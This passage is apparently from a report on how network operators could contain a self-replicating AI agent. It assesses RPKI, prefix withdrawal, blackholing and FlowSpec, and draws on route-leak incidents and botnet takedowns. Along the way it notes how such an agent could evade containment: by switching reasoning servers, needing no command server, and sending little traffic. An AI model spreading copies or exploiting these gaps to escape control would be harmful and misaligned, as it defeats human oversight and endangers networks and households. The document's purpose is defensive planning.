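A central body can publish records quickly. China's national registry raised the share of the country's routes with a record from 4 to 81 percent between April and July 2026, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. But those records protect Chinese addresses only where other networks check them.

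Hermoso explains that publishing a record carries little risk, but a network that rejects invalid routes may cut off legitimate traffic because of someone else's mistake. Operators would have the same worry about an emergency filter against an AI agent, since they would be blocking addresses based on another organisation's list.

Kentik nevertheless found that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because many of the largest networks reject them. *Keep Your Friends Close, but Your Routeservers Closer* (2023) likewise found that validation by the largest transit providers did the most to stop invalid routes from spreading worldwide. Validation at internet exchange points did not stop them, because members also exchange many routes directly. This fits Moore and colleagues' simulation, in which filters at a few dozen large providers worked much better than filters at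 the edge of customer networks.

Routing tables show which routes a network has accepted, but not where its packets end up. In *Beyond the Next Hop*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore traced packets from 1,811 autonomous systems to IPv6 prefixes with invalid announcements. When no other route to the addresses existed, 25 percent of the traces headed for the network that made the invalid announcement, and most of the others stopped early.

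To check that filtering was the cause, the researchers repeated some of the traces after 25 of the prefixes had become valid. Of the traces that had failed to show where the packets were going, 91 percent now headed for the right network. Rejecting a route can therefore stop most traffic to a block of addresses even when many networks do not reject it.

The remaining quarter is hard to eliminate. Tian and colleagues looked at networks that appeared to reject more than 99 percent of invalid routes. On average, 8.7 percent of them still sent packets towards a given invalid prefix if there was no alternative. One reason is that a network that rejects a bad route can still hand packets to a neighbour that has accepted it. Some operators may also make deliberate exceptions. Invalid routes with an innocent explanation, such as a record with the wrong maximum length, attracted traffic from 30 percent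 of networks, compared with 10 percent for unexplained ones.

A single large provider can make a visible difference by filtering. The transit provider Angola Cables apparently tightened its filtering in late April 2026, and the share of 438 invalid prefixes that still received traffic through its network fell from 45 to 20 percent in a day, and later to 5 percent.

### Deleting a record does not disconnect a network

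Registries keep the records, but deleting a network's records would not normally disconnect it, because a route without a record is "not found" and networks normally accept such routes. More than a third of routes have no record, so rejecting them all would cut off a large part of the internet.

Slides from the operators' conference APRICOT (2025) describe an RPKI outage of several hours in which all of Taiwan's own records expired, but traffic continued without disruption.

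This could change if nearly every prefix had a record. On the operators' mailing list NANOG (2026), James Bensley wrote in February that networks were years away from rejecting routes without one, because more than 95 percent of prefixes would need a record first.

A record that contradicts the real announcement has a much stronger effect than a missing one, because it makes the route invalid. Kentik mentions that a faulty record covering North Korea's four IPv4 prefixes caused a national outage.

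### The Orange España outage

The largest case so far happened in Spain on 3 January 2024. An intruder used a leaked password to get into the RIPE NCC registry account of Orange España, the country's second-largest mobile operator. *Signed but not secure* (Cartwright-Cox, 2024) reports that the intruder published records naming the wrong autonomous system for about 2 million of the company's addresses.

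The intruder published the most damaging records at about 13:50, according to an estimate in a longer version of this talk on the benjojo blog. Networks dropped the routes in stages, starting at 14:11, because each network downloads the records on its own schedule. Most of the company's estimated 9 million customers could not reach many websites for three to four hours.

Madory found in *Digging into the Orange España Hack* that the number of Orange España routes in circulation fell from about 9,200 to 7,400. The routes began to return shortly before 18:00, after the company's engineers regained control of the account and published correct records. Most of the networks monitored by Cartwright-Cox's service, bgp.tools, had a route again within about an hour. RIPE NCC later made two-factor login mandatory.

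At the height of the outage, nearly a third of the monitored networks still had a route to Orange España. Some of these networks did not validate routes, and the international Orange network apparently did not validate its Spanish subsidiary's routes. Amazon Web Services does validate routes but could still exchange traffic with Orange España. Someone familiar with its system told Cartwright-Cox that the system makes an exception when rejecting a route would cause a large shift in traffic.

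The Orange España outage is the closest thing to a real test of using RPKI to disconnect a network. It took effect within about half an hour, which is easily fast enough to respond to an agent that doubles every two days. But it disrupted service for millions of people whose devices were fine. An agent spreading among Orange España's customers could still have moved between them, because traffic inside the company's network did not depend on the rejected routes.

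Registries would also have to deliberately publish false records, which could destroy operators' trust in the system. Operators can override any record in their own software, and would have good reason to if registries used records to disconnect networks. ARIN's *NRO RPKI Program* (2025) reports that the registries are already discussing how to stop one another from claiming addresses outside their authority.

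### Checking the rest of the path

Origin validation checks only the last autonomous system in a path. Caletka (2026) points out that it therefore misses forged paths and route leaks that keep the same origin.

Autonomous System Provider Authorisation (ASPA) is a newer type of RPKI record that lists a network's transit providers. Suppose a small company buys transit from two providers and mistakenly passes routes from the first on to the second. The second provider can reject the routes because the company is not on the first provider's list. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) counted ASPA records for 556 autonomous systems at the end of 2025, up from 87 a year earlier. This was still less than 1 percent of all autonomous systems.

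BGPsec, which also relies on RPKI certificates, goes further by having each network on a path sign the announcement before passing it on. Every network on the path has to take part, and hardly any do.

ASPA and BGPsec would make it harder for an agent to divert traffic if it took over a router. Neither would affect an infected machine on a properly announced network.

### The 256-address minimum

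Networks also filter announcements by the size of the address block. The usual guidelines recommend a minimum of 256 addresses for IPv4, according to APNIC's *Measuring hyper-specific prefixes in the wild* (2022), but each network can set its own limit.

In October 2026, routing tables contained about 1.1 million IPv4 prefixes, covering 3.1 billion addresses. Without some limit, every address could have its own route. The table would then be almost 3,000 times as long, and each large router would have to store all of it.

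Measurements suggest that most networks follow the custom. In October, APNIC's router in Japan received 689,958 prefixes of exactly 256 addresses, only 702 of 128 addresses, and none smaller. At the end of 2021, public monitoring projects that collect routes from hundreds of networks recorded around 100,000 blocks smaller than 256 addresses, but such blocks don't spread far. RIPE Labs' *BGP Even More Specifics in 2017* cites NTT, a large transit provider that accepts smaller blocks but does not pass them on to its peers.

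An operator therefore can't use ordinary routes to cut a single infected home off from the whole internet. Suppose each of the 256 addresses in 203.0.113.0/24 belongs to a different household, and the one at 203.0.113.7 is infected. If the provider withdraws the prefix, the other 255 households lose their connection too.

The damage grows quickly as an agent spreads. If one household in 1,000 were infected at random, a block of 256 households would have a 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶ ≈ 23 percent chance of containing at least one infection. Withdrawing every affected block would disconnect 23 percent of all households to isolate 0.1 percent. If one household in 100 were infected, 92 percent would lose their connection.

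Providers also often announce much larger blocks. If this provider announced 203.0.0.0/16, which contains 65,536 addresses, withdrawing only the /24 would leave its addresses reachable, because other networks would use the larger route. After Orange España's outage, many of its smaller prefixes were still invalid for five days, but their addresses stayed reachable because larger, valid prefixes covered them.

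Some providers share one public IPv4 address among many customers because addresses are scarce. If 50 households shared each address, filtering a block of 256 addresses would affect 12,800 households, and filtering even a single address would affect 50. To find the infected household, the provider would need the port number and exact time of the suspicious traffic, as well as records of which customer was using that port at the time.

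The newer IPv6 addresses are not scarce, so households do not need to share them. But the smallest widely accepted IPv6 prefix is customarily a /48, and a common allocation for one household is a /56. A /48 contains 2⁸ = 256 blocks of that size, so withdrawing a /48 could again disconnect 256 homes.

Other networks could refuse an infected provider's routes without its consent. This would cause the same collateral damage, and almost all of them would have to take part, because traffic could still pass through any that did not. Route filters are therefore more useful against a network with few innocent customers, such as a hosting company run for criminals.

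### How blackholing works

Blackholing lets an operator target a single address. Operators developed it for denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood one target with traffic. Suppose such an attack hits a server at 203.0.113.7, and the hosting company asks other members of its exchange point for help:

1. The company announces 203.0.113.7/32, a prefix with only one address, and adds a tag that marks it as a blackhole request.
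2. The exchange point's route server, which distributes announcements among members, passes the request to all of them or to those the company has chosen.
3. Each member's routers accept or reject the request according to their own rules.
4. Members that accept it send all packets for 203.0.113.7 to a dead end at the exchange point, which discards them. Traffic for the other 255 addresses continues as before, because routers follow the most specific route they have.

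Legitimate users can no longer reach the server through those members either. The attackers have achieved their aim against that server, but the flood no longer congests the connection that the company's other customers use.

Operators use blackholing routinely. *Inferring BGP Blackholing Activity* found that the number of blackholed prefixes grew sixfold between 2014 and 2017, with a peak of 5,000 at once, requested by up to 400 autonomous systems. In *Down the Black Hole*, Nawrocki, Blendin and colleagues (2019) examined all blackholing requests through the route server of a large European exchange point over 104 days and found about 1,100 blackholes active at any given minute.

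Blackholing can also be fast. When Nawrocki and colleagues saw a surge of traffic before a blackholing request, the surge had usually begun no more than ten minutes earlier. They took this as a sign that software had detected the attack and sent the request automatically.

### Half of the packets get through

Blackholing was much less reliable than operators had expected. Nawrocki and colleagues found that requests to blackhole a single address stopped, on average, only about 50 percent of the packets sent to it. A quarter of these requests stopped less than 30 percent of the traffic, and another quarter stopped more than 88 percent.

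The main reason was probably the 256-address minimum. A router with the usual settings rejects a blackholing request for a single address because the prefix is too small, unless its operator adds an exception, and many operators had not. Of the 100 networks that sent the most traffic to blackholed addresses, 55 ignored the requests almost completely, 32 followed them almost completely and 13 were inconsistent.

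Requests for blocks of 256 to 1,024 addresses worked far better, stopping 93 to 99 percent of packets. An operator therefore had to choose between a precise request that many networks ignored and a broad one that most followed. These figures come from one exchange point in 2018 and 2019, and more networks may have added the exception since then.

Blackholing also prevents the operator from telling whether an attack is still going on, because other networks discard the traffic. Operators in the study repeatedly lifted their requests to find out, then renewed them. This check works for a flood, which is obvious within seconds, but an AI agent that contacted a few machines a day might seem to have gone away.

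### One server or thousands of homes

Blackholing discards traffic by its destination, so it works best when an outbreak depends on a few addresses. If thousands of copies took instructions from one command server, a single request could cut many of them off from it. Operators have blocked botnet servers this way. Copies of an agent like the Toronto worm could switch between several machines for their reasoning, so blackholing would take a separate request for each of those machines, and more requests as the agent spread.

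Cutting off infected homes would be much harder. Blackholing a household's address stops replies from reaching it but does not stop it from sending packets. An operator can also set up its own routers to discard traffic from a listed address, but a request to other networks normally covers only traffic to that address. Operators would need 10,000 requests to cover 10,000 homes, about nine times as many as were active at the European exchange point.

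Suppose operators sent all 10,000 requests immediately and each one stopped half of the agent's connections. By the estimate used earlier for unfiltered paths, a doubling time of 2 days would rise to 4, which would slow the outbreak but not end it.

A network is also normally allowed to request blackholing only for its own addresses, since otherwise anyone could use it to take a competitor offline. A request to blackhole an infected home would therefore have to come from the home's access provider. But that provider can disconnect the household directly or place it in a walled garden, which works far better. So blackholing adds little if the provider cooperates, and is normally unavailable if it doesn't.

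### Sending out packet filters with FlowSpec

During the Slammer outbreak, operators had to install packet filters on their own equipment while the worm was clogging their networks. FlowSpec lets an operator send a filter to many routers at once:

1. An engineer or a detection system writes a rule that describes the traffic, for example by source, destination, protocol, port or packet size.
2. The rule also states what to do with matching packets, such as dropping them or limiting their rate.
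3. BGP distributes the rule to the operator's routers, and to other networks that have agreed to accept it.
4. Each router checks whether the sender may make rules for that destination, then applies the filter to passing traffic.

One rule that matched Slammer's port and packet size would have stopped the worm's traffic on every router that received it.

Such precise filters could replace blackholing in most floods. Nawrocki and colleagues simulated filters that dropped only traffic from services that attackers commonly misuse. In 90 percent of the attacks they could analyse, these filters would have blocked the flood completely without taking the victim offline. The other 10 percent were harder to filter, partly because the attackers used random or changing ports. The study did not test FlowSpec itself. Little is known about how widely operators use FlowSpec, because most rules stay inside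 one company's network and don't appear in public route monitoring data.

Unlike ordinary blackholing, a FlowSpec rule can drop packets from an infected address as well as packets to it. But someone still has to find the address, and routers often have room for only a few thousand such rules. That might be enough early in an outbreak, but with 100,000 infected homes, access providers would have to do most of the blocking. If operators did not know the addresses, they would have to filter on some other distinctive feature, which an agent's traffic might not have.

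Operators are also cautious about accepting rules from other companies, because faulty rules spread as quickly as correct ones. A faulty FlowSpec rule contributed to a major outage at the American provider CenturyLink in 2020.

### How the controls compare

The table compares the controls against the four aims of containment.

| Control | Stop new infections | Cut contact between copies | Stop harm to targets | Eradicate the agent |
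|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPKI with origin validation | No, if the infected machines are on properly announced networks | No, for the same reason | Only harm that involves falsely announced addresses | No |
| ASPA and BGPsec | No | No | Only harm that involves leaked routes or forged paths | No |
| Withdrawing or rejecting a prefix | Partly: stops most connections to other networks, but cuts off at least 256 addresses | Partly: copies inside the same network can still reach each other | Partly: one-way floods can still get out | No |
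| Blackholing | Very little: needs a request for each infected address and normally blocks only replies | Useful against a few command servers, weak against many scattered copies | Useful against floods, but takes the victim offline | No |
| FlowSpec | Yes, if operators know the infected addresses or the traffic has a distinctive feature | Yes, under the same conditions | Yes for most floods, less so for attacks that look like web traffic | No |

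## Case reports on major route leaks and routing outages

Routing accidents are the best record of how quickly network operators notice a problem, reach each other and change their routes. They include route leaks and outages in which routes disappear or routers stop exchanging them. Leaks are still common. Antipov (2026) reports in *Интернет лихорадит* that the security company Curator counted 11 global leaks between July and September 2026, and that the number of networks causing leaks had fallen by only 6.4 percent in a year.

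### The telephone calls about AS 7007

At 11:30 am on 25 April 1997, a router at the American provider MAI Network Services received about 23,000 routes from a customer, another provider. MAI had no filter to reject routes the customer should not have sent. The router split the routes into more than 73,000 routes for smaller blocks of addresses, perhaps because of a software bug, and announced them as if the addresses belonged to MAI's network, AS 7007. Routers in other networks selected these routes because they were more specific, and so sent traffic for much of the internet towards MAI.

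Bono (1997) described MAI's response in *7007 Explanation and Apology*. A monitoring system raised an alarm because the routing table had become too long. At 11:45, MAI closed its BGP connection to its transit provider, Sprint, and contacted Sprint. Other providers kept calling to complain that MAI was announcing their routes. At 12:15, MAI's staff unplugged everything. Ten minutes later, Sprint phoned to say it still saw the routes and was about to cut the line. MAI's router no longer had power, but MAI told Sprint to go ahead.

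MAI could no longer post an explanation online, so Avi Freedman of Net Access, another provider, posted one on its behalf in NANOG's *7007* (1997). Nobody was in charge of the wider response. Corbato (1997) quotes an operator who had started filtering all routes from AS 7007 and wanted everyone else to do so until MAI apologised. According to the RISKS Digest (1997), internet providers lost contact with nearly all US backbone operators, some for up to three hours.

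### A national block that reached the whole internet

In February 2008, Pakistan's government ordered internet providers to block YouTube. *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008) points out that the obvious method was a packet filter, but Pakistan Telecom instead announced a route to 256 addresses that included YouTube's website. Its transit provider, PCCW Global, passed the announcement on to the rest of the internet. YouTube was announcing a larger block of 1,024 addresses. Routers use the route with the smallest matching block, so they sent YouTube's traffic to Pakistan Telecom.

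The false route finished spreading within two minutes, according to RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* (2008). YouTube responded after 80 minutes by announcing the same 256 addresses. Eleven minutes later it announced them as two blocks of 128, which routers everywhere should have preferred over the false route. But most networks reject such small blocks, and only 21 of the networks that RIPE NCC monitored had a route to one of them, compared with 105 for the block of 256. *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack* (Ulevitch, 2008) adds that YouTube's transit providers apparently did not accept even its announcement of 256 addresses. Strict filters can therefore delay a repair as well as stop a false route.

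The hijack ended when PCCW withdrew Pakistan Telecom's own routes but left those of other Pakistani networks in place. Karrenberg (2008) wrote in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of youtube.com hijack* that YouTube had become unreachable from "most, if not all, of the Internet". The case study itself is more cautious and notes that routing data cannot show how many sites lost access.

### The company that didn't answer

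DQE Communications, a provider in Pennsylvania, used software that split routes into smaller blocks to steer traffic inside its own network. On 24 June 2019, DQE sent these routes to a customer, Allegheny Technologies, which also bought a connection from Verizon. Allegheny passed the routes to Verizon, which passed them on to other networks. DQE and Allegheny could not carry the resulting traffic, according to the Internet Society's *BGP super-blunder*.

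The leak affected about 2,400 networks, a few percent of the total. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, lost about 15 percent of its global traffic at the worst point. Cloudflare's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet* reports that the company struggled to reach anyone at first, when it was early morning in Pennsylvania. A Cloudflare engineer eventually reached someone at DQE who could stop the announcements, and the two companies fixed the problem over the phone. Verizon had still not replied more than eight hours after the incident.

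Three large networks, Telia, NTT and AT&T, avoided the leak without calling anyone because they already had a simple filter (Levy, 2019, *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts*). The largest transit providers all connect to each other directly, so none of them should receive a route to one such provider through another. The filter rejected every route that broke this rule.

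In 1997, 2008 and 2019, the company that most wanted the leak to end needed another company to act. Telephone calls were important in 1997 and 2019, but the RIPE NCC timeline of the 2008 leak does not record who persuaded PCCW to act. Against an AI agent, operators would have to persuade many more companies. If most infections were on 100 networks, as with Mirai, a small team could phone every network's operator within a day or two. Verizon's silence in 2019 suggests that some operators would not respond, even when their own customers were losing service.

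### When one faulty rule reaches every router

CenturyLink's outage on 30 August 2020 began when someone sent out a faulty FlowSpec filtering rule that stopped the company's routers from exchanging BGP messages. According to a statement quoted in Qrator's *(Yet another one) CenturyLink BGP incident and the blinking Internet* (2020), CenturyLink discovered the problem at 10:04 UTC. Cloudflare had first seen errors a minute earlier. But the repair took hours. Prince (2020), in *August 30th 2020*, puts the end of the outage at about 14:30, while Medina and Kesavan, in *CenturyLink / Level 3 Outage Analysis*, put it at about 15:30.

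Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, suggested that the routers might have been stuck in a loop. Each router would have applied the rule, lost its BGP connections and therefore the rule, then reconnected and received it again. The load could have made it hard for engineers to log in. Several other large providers cut their links to CenturyLink, apparently at its request, which gave its routers fewer announcements to process. Prince also thought a CenturyLink customer might have issued the rule, which would have made it harder to trace.

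Global traffic fell by 3.5 percent. Cloudflare's systems moved its traffic to other providers in 48 cities within eight minutes, but this didn't help websites or households whose only connection was through CenturyLink.

A filter pushed from one place can therefore fail across a whole network, though of these cases, only CenturyLink's was caused by a filter. Prince mentions that FlowSpec also caused an earlier outage at Cloudflare, which no longer uses it. Other central changes have failed similarly. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe an automated clean-up task that was supposed to remove a few customers' prefixes but began removing all of them. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, by which time it had withdrawn about 1,100 prefixes, a quarter of the total. Repairing everything took more than four hours longer.

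The task affected only a quarter of the prefixes because it worked through them gradually. Operators could also introduce an emergency filter against an AI agent gradually, starting with a few routers. If the agent's infections doubled every two days, six hours of testing would let the outbreak grow by about 9 percent, which seems acceptable if the testing prevents another outage like CenturyLink's.

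Cloudflare also plans an automatic brake on unusually large or fast withdrawals. It would limit accidents, but it could also interrupt a deliberate emergency withdrawal unless engineers could override it.

### Facebook's engineers lose access to their own network

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's staff ran a maintenance command that accidentally disconnected all its data centres from each other. A checking tool should have stopped the command but had a bug. Facebook's name servers, which give other computers the addresses of its services, were set to withdraw their own BGP routes if they lost contact with the data centres. When they did this, Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram became unreachable.

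Facebook (2021) explained that its engineers could not reach the data centres through either the normal network or the separate one kept for emergencies. Many of their tools for investigating outages also depended on the name servers. The company had to send people to the data centres, where security measures slowed their entry and made the equipment hard to change.

Facebook then had to restore its services gradually. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have caused new failures. Regular drills helped, although none had simulated the loss of the whole network.

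The outage also put pressure on other companies. Martinho and Strickx report in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* that name servers around the world handled 30 times as many queries as usual because apps and users kept retrying. Operators who cut off many services at once to contain an agent should expect a similar surge.

Operators planning a large disconnection would need a way to talk to each other and control their routers without the network they were about to cut. Sites that disconnected during the Morris worm in 1988 had the same problem. A second network isn't enough if the same failure can disable both, as happened at Facebook. Operators would also need tools, passwords and telephone numbers that are available when the main network is down.

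### Withdrawn routes that stay in use

Disconnecting AS 7007 did not immediately remove its routes. Almost two hours after MAI unplugged its router, Sprint's technicians still could not clear them. Freedman's company deleted them repeatedly, but they came back from Sprint, UUNET and MCI. Some lasted until about 7 pm, nearly seven hours after the router lost power. Engineers call a route stuck like this a "zombie", a term Cloudflare's *BGP Role model* also uses.

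In 2020, CenturyLink kept announcing routes after their owners had withdrawn them. Some of Cloudflare's customers had other connections, but traffic meant for them kept going to CenturyLink and never arrived.

In the other cases, withdrawals seem to have worked normally. By 21:23, none of the networks that RIPE NCC monitored still used the false YouTube route, which PCCW had withdrawn 22 minutes earlier. Facebook's name servers became unreachable within minutes. Stuck routes therefore seem to come from overloaded or malfunctioning routers, and an emergency that changed many routes at once could cause such a fault.

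A seven-hour delay would not ruin an attempt to contain a slow agent. Even if withdrawing an infected prefix had no effect during those seven hours, an outbreak that doubles every two days would grow by only about 11 percent. The delay would matter far more for a worm as fast as Mirai, whose infections would double more than five times in the same period.

Emergency blocks can also outlast the emergency. According to a message posted on the NANOG list years after the leak, some people were still filtering AS 7007.

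### From 25 minutes to seven hours

Operators can repair a leak quickly if they caused it and still control the router. On 22 January 2026, an automated change at Cloudflare made a router in Miami announce routes that it should have kept internal. Herdes and Strickx (2026), in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*, report that engineers began investigating after 15 minutes and reversed the change 10 minutes later. They didn't need help from another company. The leak affected only IPv6, and the router discarded up to 12 gigabits per second of traffic that was not meant for Cloudflare.

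| Incident | First response | Duration | Who had to act or make contact | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS 7007, 1997 | 15 minutes | 7.5 hours until the last routes went | MAI and Sprint, by telephone | Nearly all US backbone operators |
| YouTube, 2008 | 80 minutes | 2.2 hours | PCCW had to withdraw the route | One website, across most of the internet |
| Verizon, 2019 | Not recorded | 2.1 hours | Cloudflare phoned DQE | About 2,400 networks |
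| CenturyLink, 2020 | 1 minute | 4.5 to 5.5 hours | Other large providers disconnected from CenturyLink | 3.5 percent of global traffic |
| Facebook, 2021 | About 10 minutes, by Cloudflare | 5.5 to 7 hours | Facebook sent engineers to its data centres | All of Facebook's services |
| Cloudflare, January 2026 | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | Cloudflare alone | IPv6 traffic through one router |

The longer duration for Facebook comes from ThousandEyes' *Facebook Outage Analysis*, which measured the time until Facebook's apps worked again. Martinho and Strickx measured only how long Facebook's domain name could not be resolved.

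Not all recent leaks have been repaired as quickly as Cloudflare's. In May 2025, the American provider Cox announced about 4,650 extra routes, 0.5 percent of the IPv4 total, and took about three hours to withdraw them, according to APNIC's *Analysis of a route leak* (2025).

Automatic detection also has limits. APNIC's *Ephemeral leaks and automated BGP route leak detection* (2026) argues that many, and perhaps most, of the leaks reported by Cloudflare's public monitoring service are "ephemeral", which makes the serious ones harder to pick out. In *Would You Have Noticed?* (2026), Motaali tested a routing-anomaly detector with a network's own staff. It worked within one network but not across networks of different shapes, so an internet-wide warning system would probably need adjusting for each network.

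### One faulty router or thousands of infected homes

All these incidents lasted less than eight hours, far below the 2.9-day limit for isolating each copy of a slow agent. But each began at a single company, often on a single router, and correcting the fault there removed the cause. Ten thousand infected homes would be separate sources on legitimate networks with correct routes, so disconnecting one would not stop the others.

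Nearly everyone also wanted the leaks to end, including the companies that caused them. MAI disconnected itself voluntarily, and DQE's staff worked with Cloudflare by phone. A provider would have less reason to quarantine its own infected customers.

Engineers could also easily see whether a repair had worked. They knew which routes to restore, and Levy could use public routing records to time the start and end of the Verizon leak to the second. An agent's copies would not show up in those records if they used ordinary connections.

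## Cases of cutting off command servers, domains and hosting companies

A botnet can have millions of infected machines but only a few servers that give them instructions. Network companies have often tried to stop botnets by disconnecting those servers or taking over the domain names that lead to them. Some of these operations worked for years and others for only a few hours.

### McColo loses both its connections

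In 2008 McColo, a hosting company in California, housed the command servers of six major spam botnets. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, had warned about it for several years. Clayton (2009) recounts in *How much did shutting down McColo help?* that complaints achieved nothing until the Washington Post showed the results of an investigation to McColo's two transit providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. Both withdrew their service, and McColo went offline on 11 November.

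Spam fell immediately, because the infected computers no longer received instructions. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year's spam, puts the drop at 70 percent. Clayton studied the email arriving at a British provider with about 150,000 customers. One of the provider's filters rejected messages to nonexistent addresses. It caught as many as 900,000 a day before the cutoff and about 50,000 a day afterward, while the amount of ordinary email hardly changed.

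But nobody had cleaned the infected computers, and the spammers soon found other ways to use them. A security company quoted in eWeek's *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback* reported that spam had doubled since the last week of November, to about 40 percent of its September level. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) dates spam's full recovery to the second half of March, about four months after the disconnection.

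*Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) found that spam recovered unevenly. Spam received by a company in Tokyo stayed at about half its peak for more than four months, whereas spam at a site on a research network was almost back to its old level by April. The study identified computers infected with Srizbi, one of the botnets run from McColo, by a quirk in the way they opened connections. Srizbi's share of the spam the Tokyo company received fell from 30–45 percent in mid-2008 to 2–8 percent in early 2009. The disconnection had badly damaged this botnet, and other botnets sent most of the spam that came back.

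### A weekend online

The Saturday after its disconnection, McColo got back online through TeliaSonera, a Swedish provider with a router nearby (Kirk 2008). TeliaSonera cut it off again after complaints, but by then thousands of computers in another botnet, Rustock, had probably received an update that moved them to a command server in Russia, according to the security company FireEye (eWeek, *mccolo shutdown strands tons of zombies*). One provider that had not heard about McColo, or had not checked, was probably enough to let the criminals rescue part of their botnet.

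If Srizbi's computers lost their command server, they tried a series of backup domain names that the criminals could register later. FireEye registered these names first and kept the criminals out for about two weeks. The criminals regained control when FireEye could not afford to keep registering them.

Spam recovered faster after later disconnections. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that it recovered in less than a month after the hosting company 3FN went down in 2009, and in two days after Real Host did. Criminals had apparently learned not to depend on a single host.

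If all copies of an AI agent relied on a model running at one hosting company, the company's transit providers could stop them in the same way. But the providers would have to cut the company off completely the first time, and warn other providers not to take it on as a customer.

### Conficker's list of names

Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008, tried to get instructions from a new list of 250 domain names each day, so defenders had no fixed command server to disconnect. Every infected computer generated the same list, which the worm's author could work out in advance. The author needed to register only one of the names to send instructions, so defenders had to register or block all 250 every day.

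Researchers also worked out the list of domain names. In early 2009 they joined Microsoft, ICANN (the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system) and several domain registries, which manage endings such as .com. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review written for the US government from interviews with 15 of the group's members, reports that ICANN waived its registration fees, which it had never been asked to do before. The Chinese registry agreed to block its share of the names as soon as a local holiday was over. By 12 February the group had registered every name for the next ten days.

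Within weeks, the worm's author released a new version that generated 50,000 names a day across more than 100 country-code domains. Each infected computer tried 500 of them. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the registries that ran those domains to cooperate. Some told ICANN that they would need a court order to take over a name that someone already owned, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. The vast majority eventually cooperated.

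The longer list was much harder to block, but each name on it was less useful to the author. If a computer picked its 500 names at random, it had a 1 percent chance of trying any particular one. To reach half of the infected computers in a day, the author would have needed about 69 unblocked names, because 1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. With the earlier versions, the author could reach almost every infected computer that was switched on through a single unblocked name.

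Through human error, the group missed one domain name on 10 March and another on 17 March. The author used them to update more computers to the new version, bringing the total to nearly a million. On 1 April, when these computers started using the longer list, the group had blocked every name and nothing happened. But the new version could also pass updates directly between infected computers. A week later the author used this route to install fake antivirus software, which blocking domain names could not prevent.

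### What Conficker's defenders could not do

Most of the group's members were volunteers with other jobs, and many worked nights and weekends. They had to check every name because the worm sometimes generated names that were already registered. The list for 13 March included a domain owned by Southwest Airlines, which had to redirect it to keep millions of infected computers from overwhelming its website. The group occasionally took down legitimate sites by mistake but restored them quickly. Within about a year it had blocked several million names.

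Members told The Rendon Group that their biggest success was keeping Conficker's author from controlling the botnet and that their biggest failure was not cleaning the infected computers. A year after the worm appeared, it was still on somewhere between 5 and 13 million computers. It also kept spreading, because it needed no instructions to do so. In May 2009 the security company Symantec estimated that the worm was infecting 50,000 computers a day, some for the second time.

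*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the Conficker Working Group's records to follow the clean-up in 62 countries. Nearly a million computers still had the worm after six years, although its author had abandoned it long before. Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national programmes to help internet providers contact infected customers, but these had no visible effect on how fast Conficker disappeared. The paper suggests that some providers did not think a worm without a controller was worth the trouble.

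That judgement was reasonable for Conficker, which could not do much damage without its author. It would be a mistake with an AI agent, because a copy that could plan its own attacks would not need to wait for instructions. Blocking its command channel would leave it about as dangerous as before.

### One domain name stops WannaCry

The WannaCry worm encrypted files on Windows computers in May 2017. Before doing anything else, each copy tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name that nobody had registered, and it stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the name on the first day of the outbreak and registered it for about $11, hoping to monitor the infections. He learned only afterwards that this had halted most of the spread.

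The domain did not help people whose files the worm had already encrypted. It also failed to protect computers that could not reach it, including some on company networks that allowed web access only through a proxy server. A network operator that blocked the domain as suspicious would have made the outbreak worse, because copies that got no answer kept spreading. Other criminals attacked the domain with Mirai botnets, apparently to revive the worm. Versions that used a different domain, or had no off switch, appeared within days. In August 2018, a variant stopped production at factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

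Network defenders can't count on finding a kill switch like WannaCry's in an AI agent, but the risk of blocking traffic before studying the code still applies. Hutchins's domain registration worked because it let the worm get a response, which most emergency filters would block.

### Kimwolf and the TV boxes

The Aisuru botnet and its offshoot, Kimwolf, are the closest criminal counterpart to the household replicator that Zhou and Freeman described at Anthropic. Aisuru infected routers, cameras and video recorders. Kimwolf, which appeared in August 2025, specialised in unofficial Android TV boxes like those in Zhou and Freeman's experiment. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet's swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers* explains that Kimwolf reached these boxes through residential proxy services, which sell access to the internet through other people's home connections. This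 exposed devices that a home router would normally have shielded.

The Kimwolf botnet had about 800,000 devices by mid-October 2025 and more than 2 million by January 2026. An earlier police operation may have helped it grow. In August 2025, authorities seized the infrastructure of another botnet, Rapper Bot, and arrested its alleged leader. Chris Formosa of the network operator Lumen told CyberScoop that this cleared the way for Aisuru and Kimwolf.

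In September 2025 Aisuru hit a target with 29.7 terabits of traffic per second, about 50 times as much as Mirai had sent to Brian Krebs's website nine years earlier. The attack lasted 69 seconds. CyberScoop notes that such attacks can also congest networks and disrupt services that were not the target. An access provider would have a strong reason to find its infected customers if its own network became congested, but not if those customers hosted an AI agent that generated little traffic.

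### Five hundred and fifty servers

Lumen began blocking Kimwolf's command servers in October 2025 by discarding their traffic on its own network, a form of blackholing. Over four months, it blocked more than 550 servers belonging to the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets. The botnets' operators sent Lumen a rude message inside their attack traffic, apparently in response. Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers* reports that they adapted and restored operations within hours.

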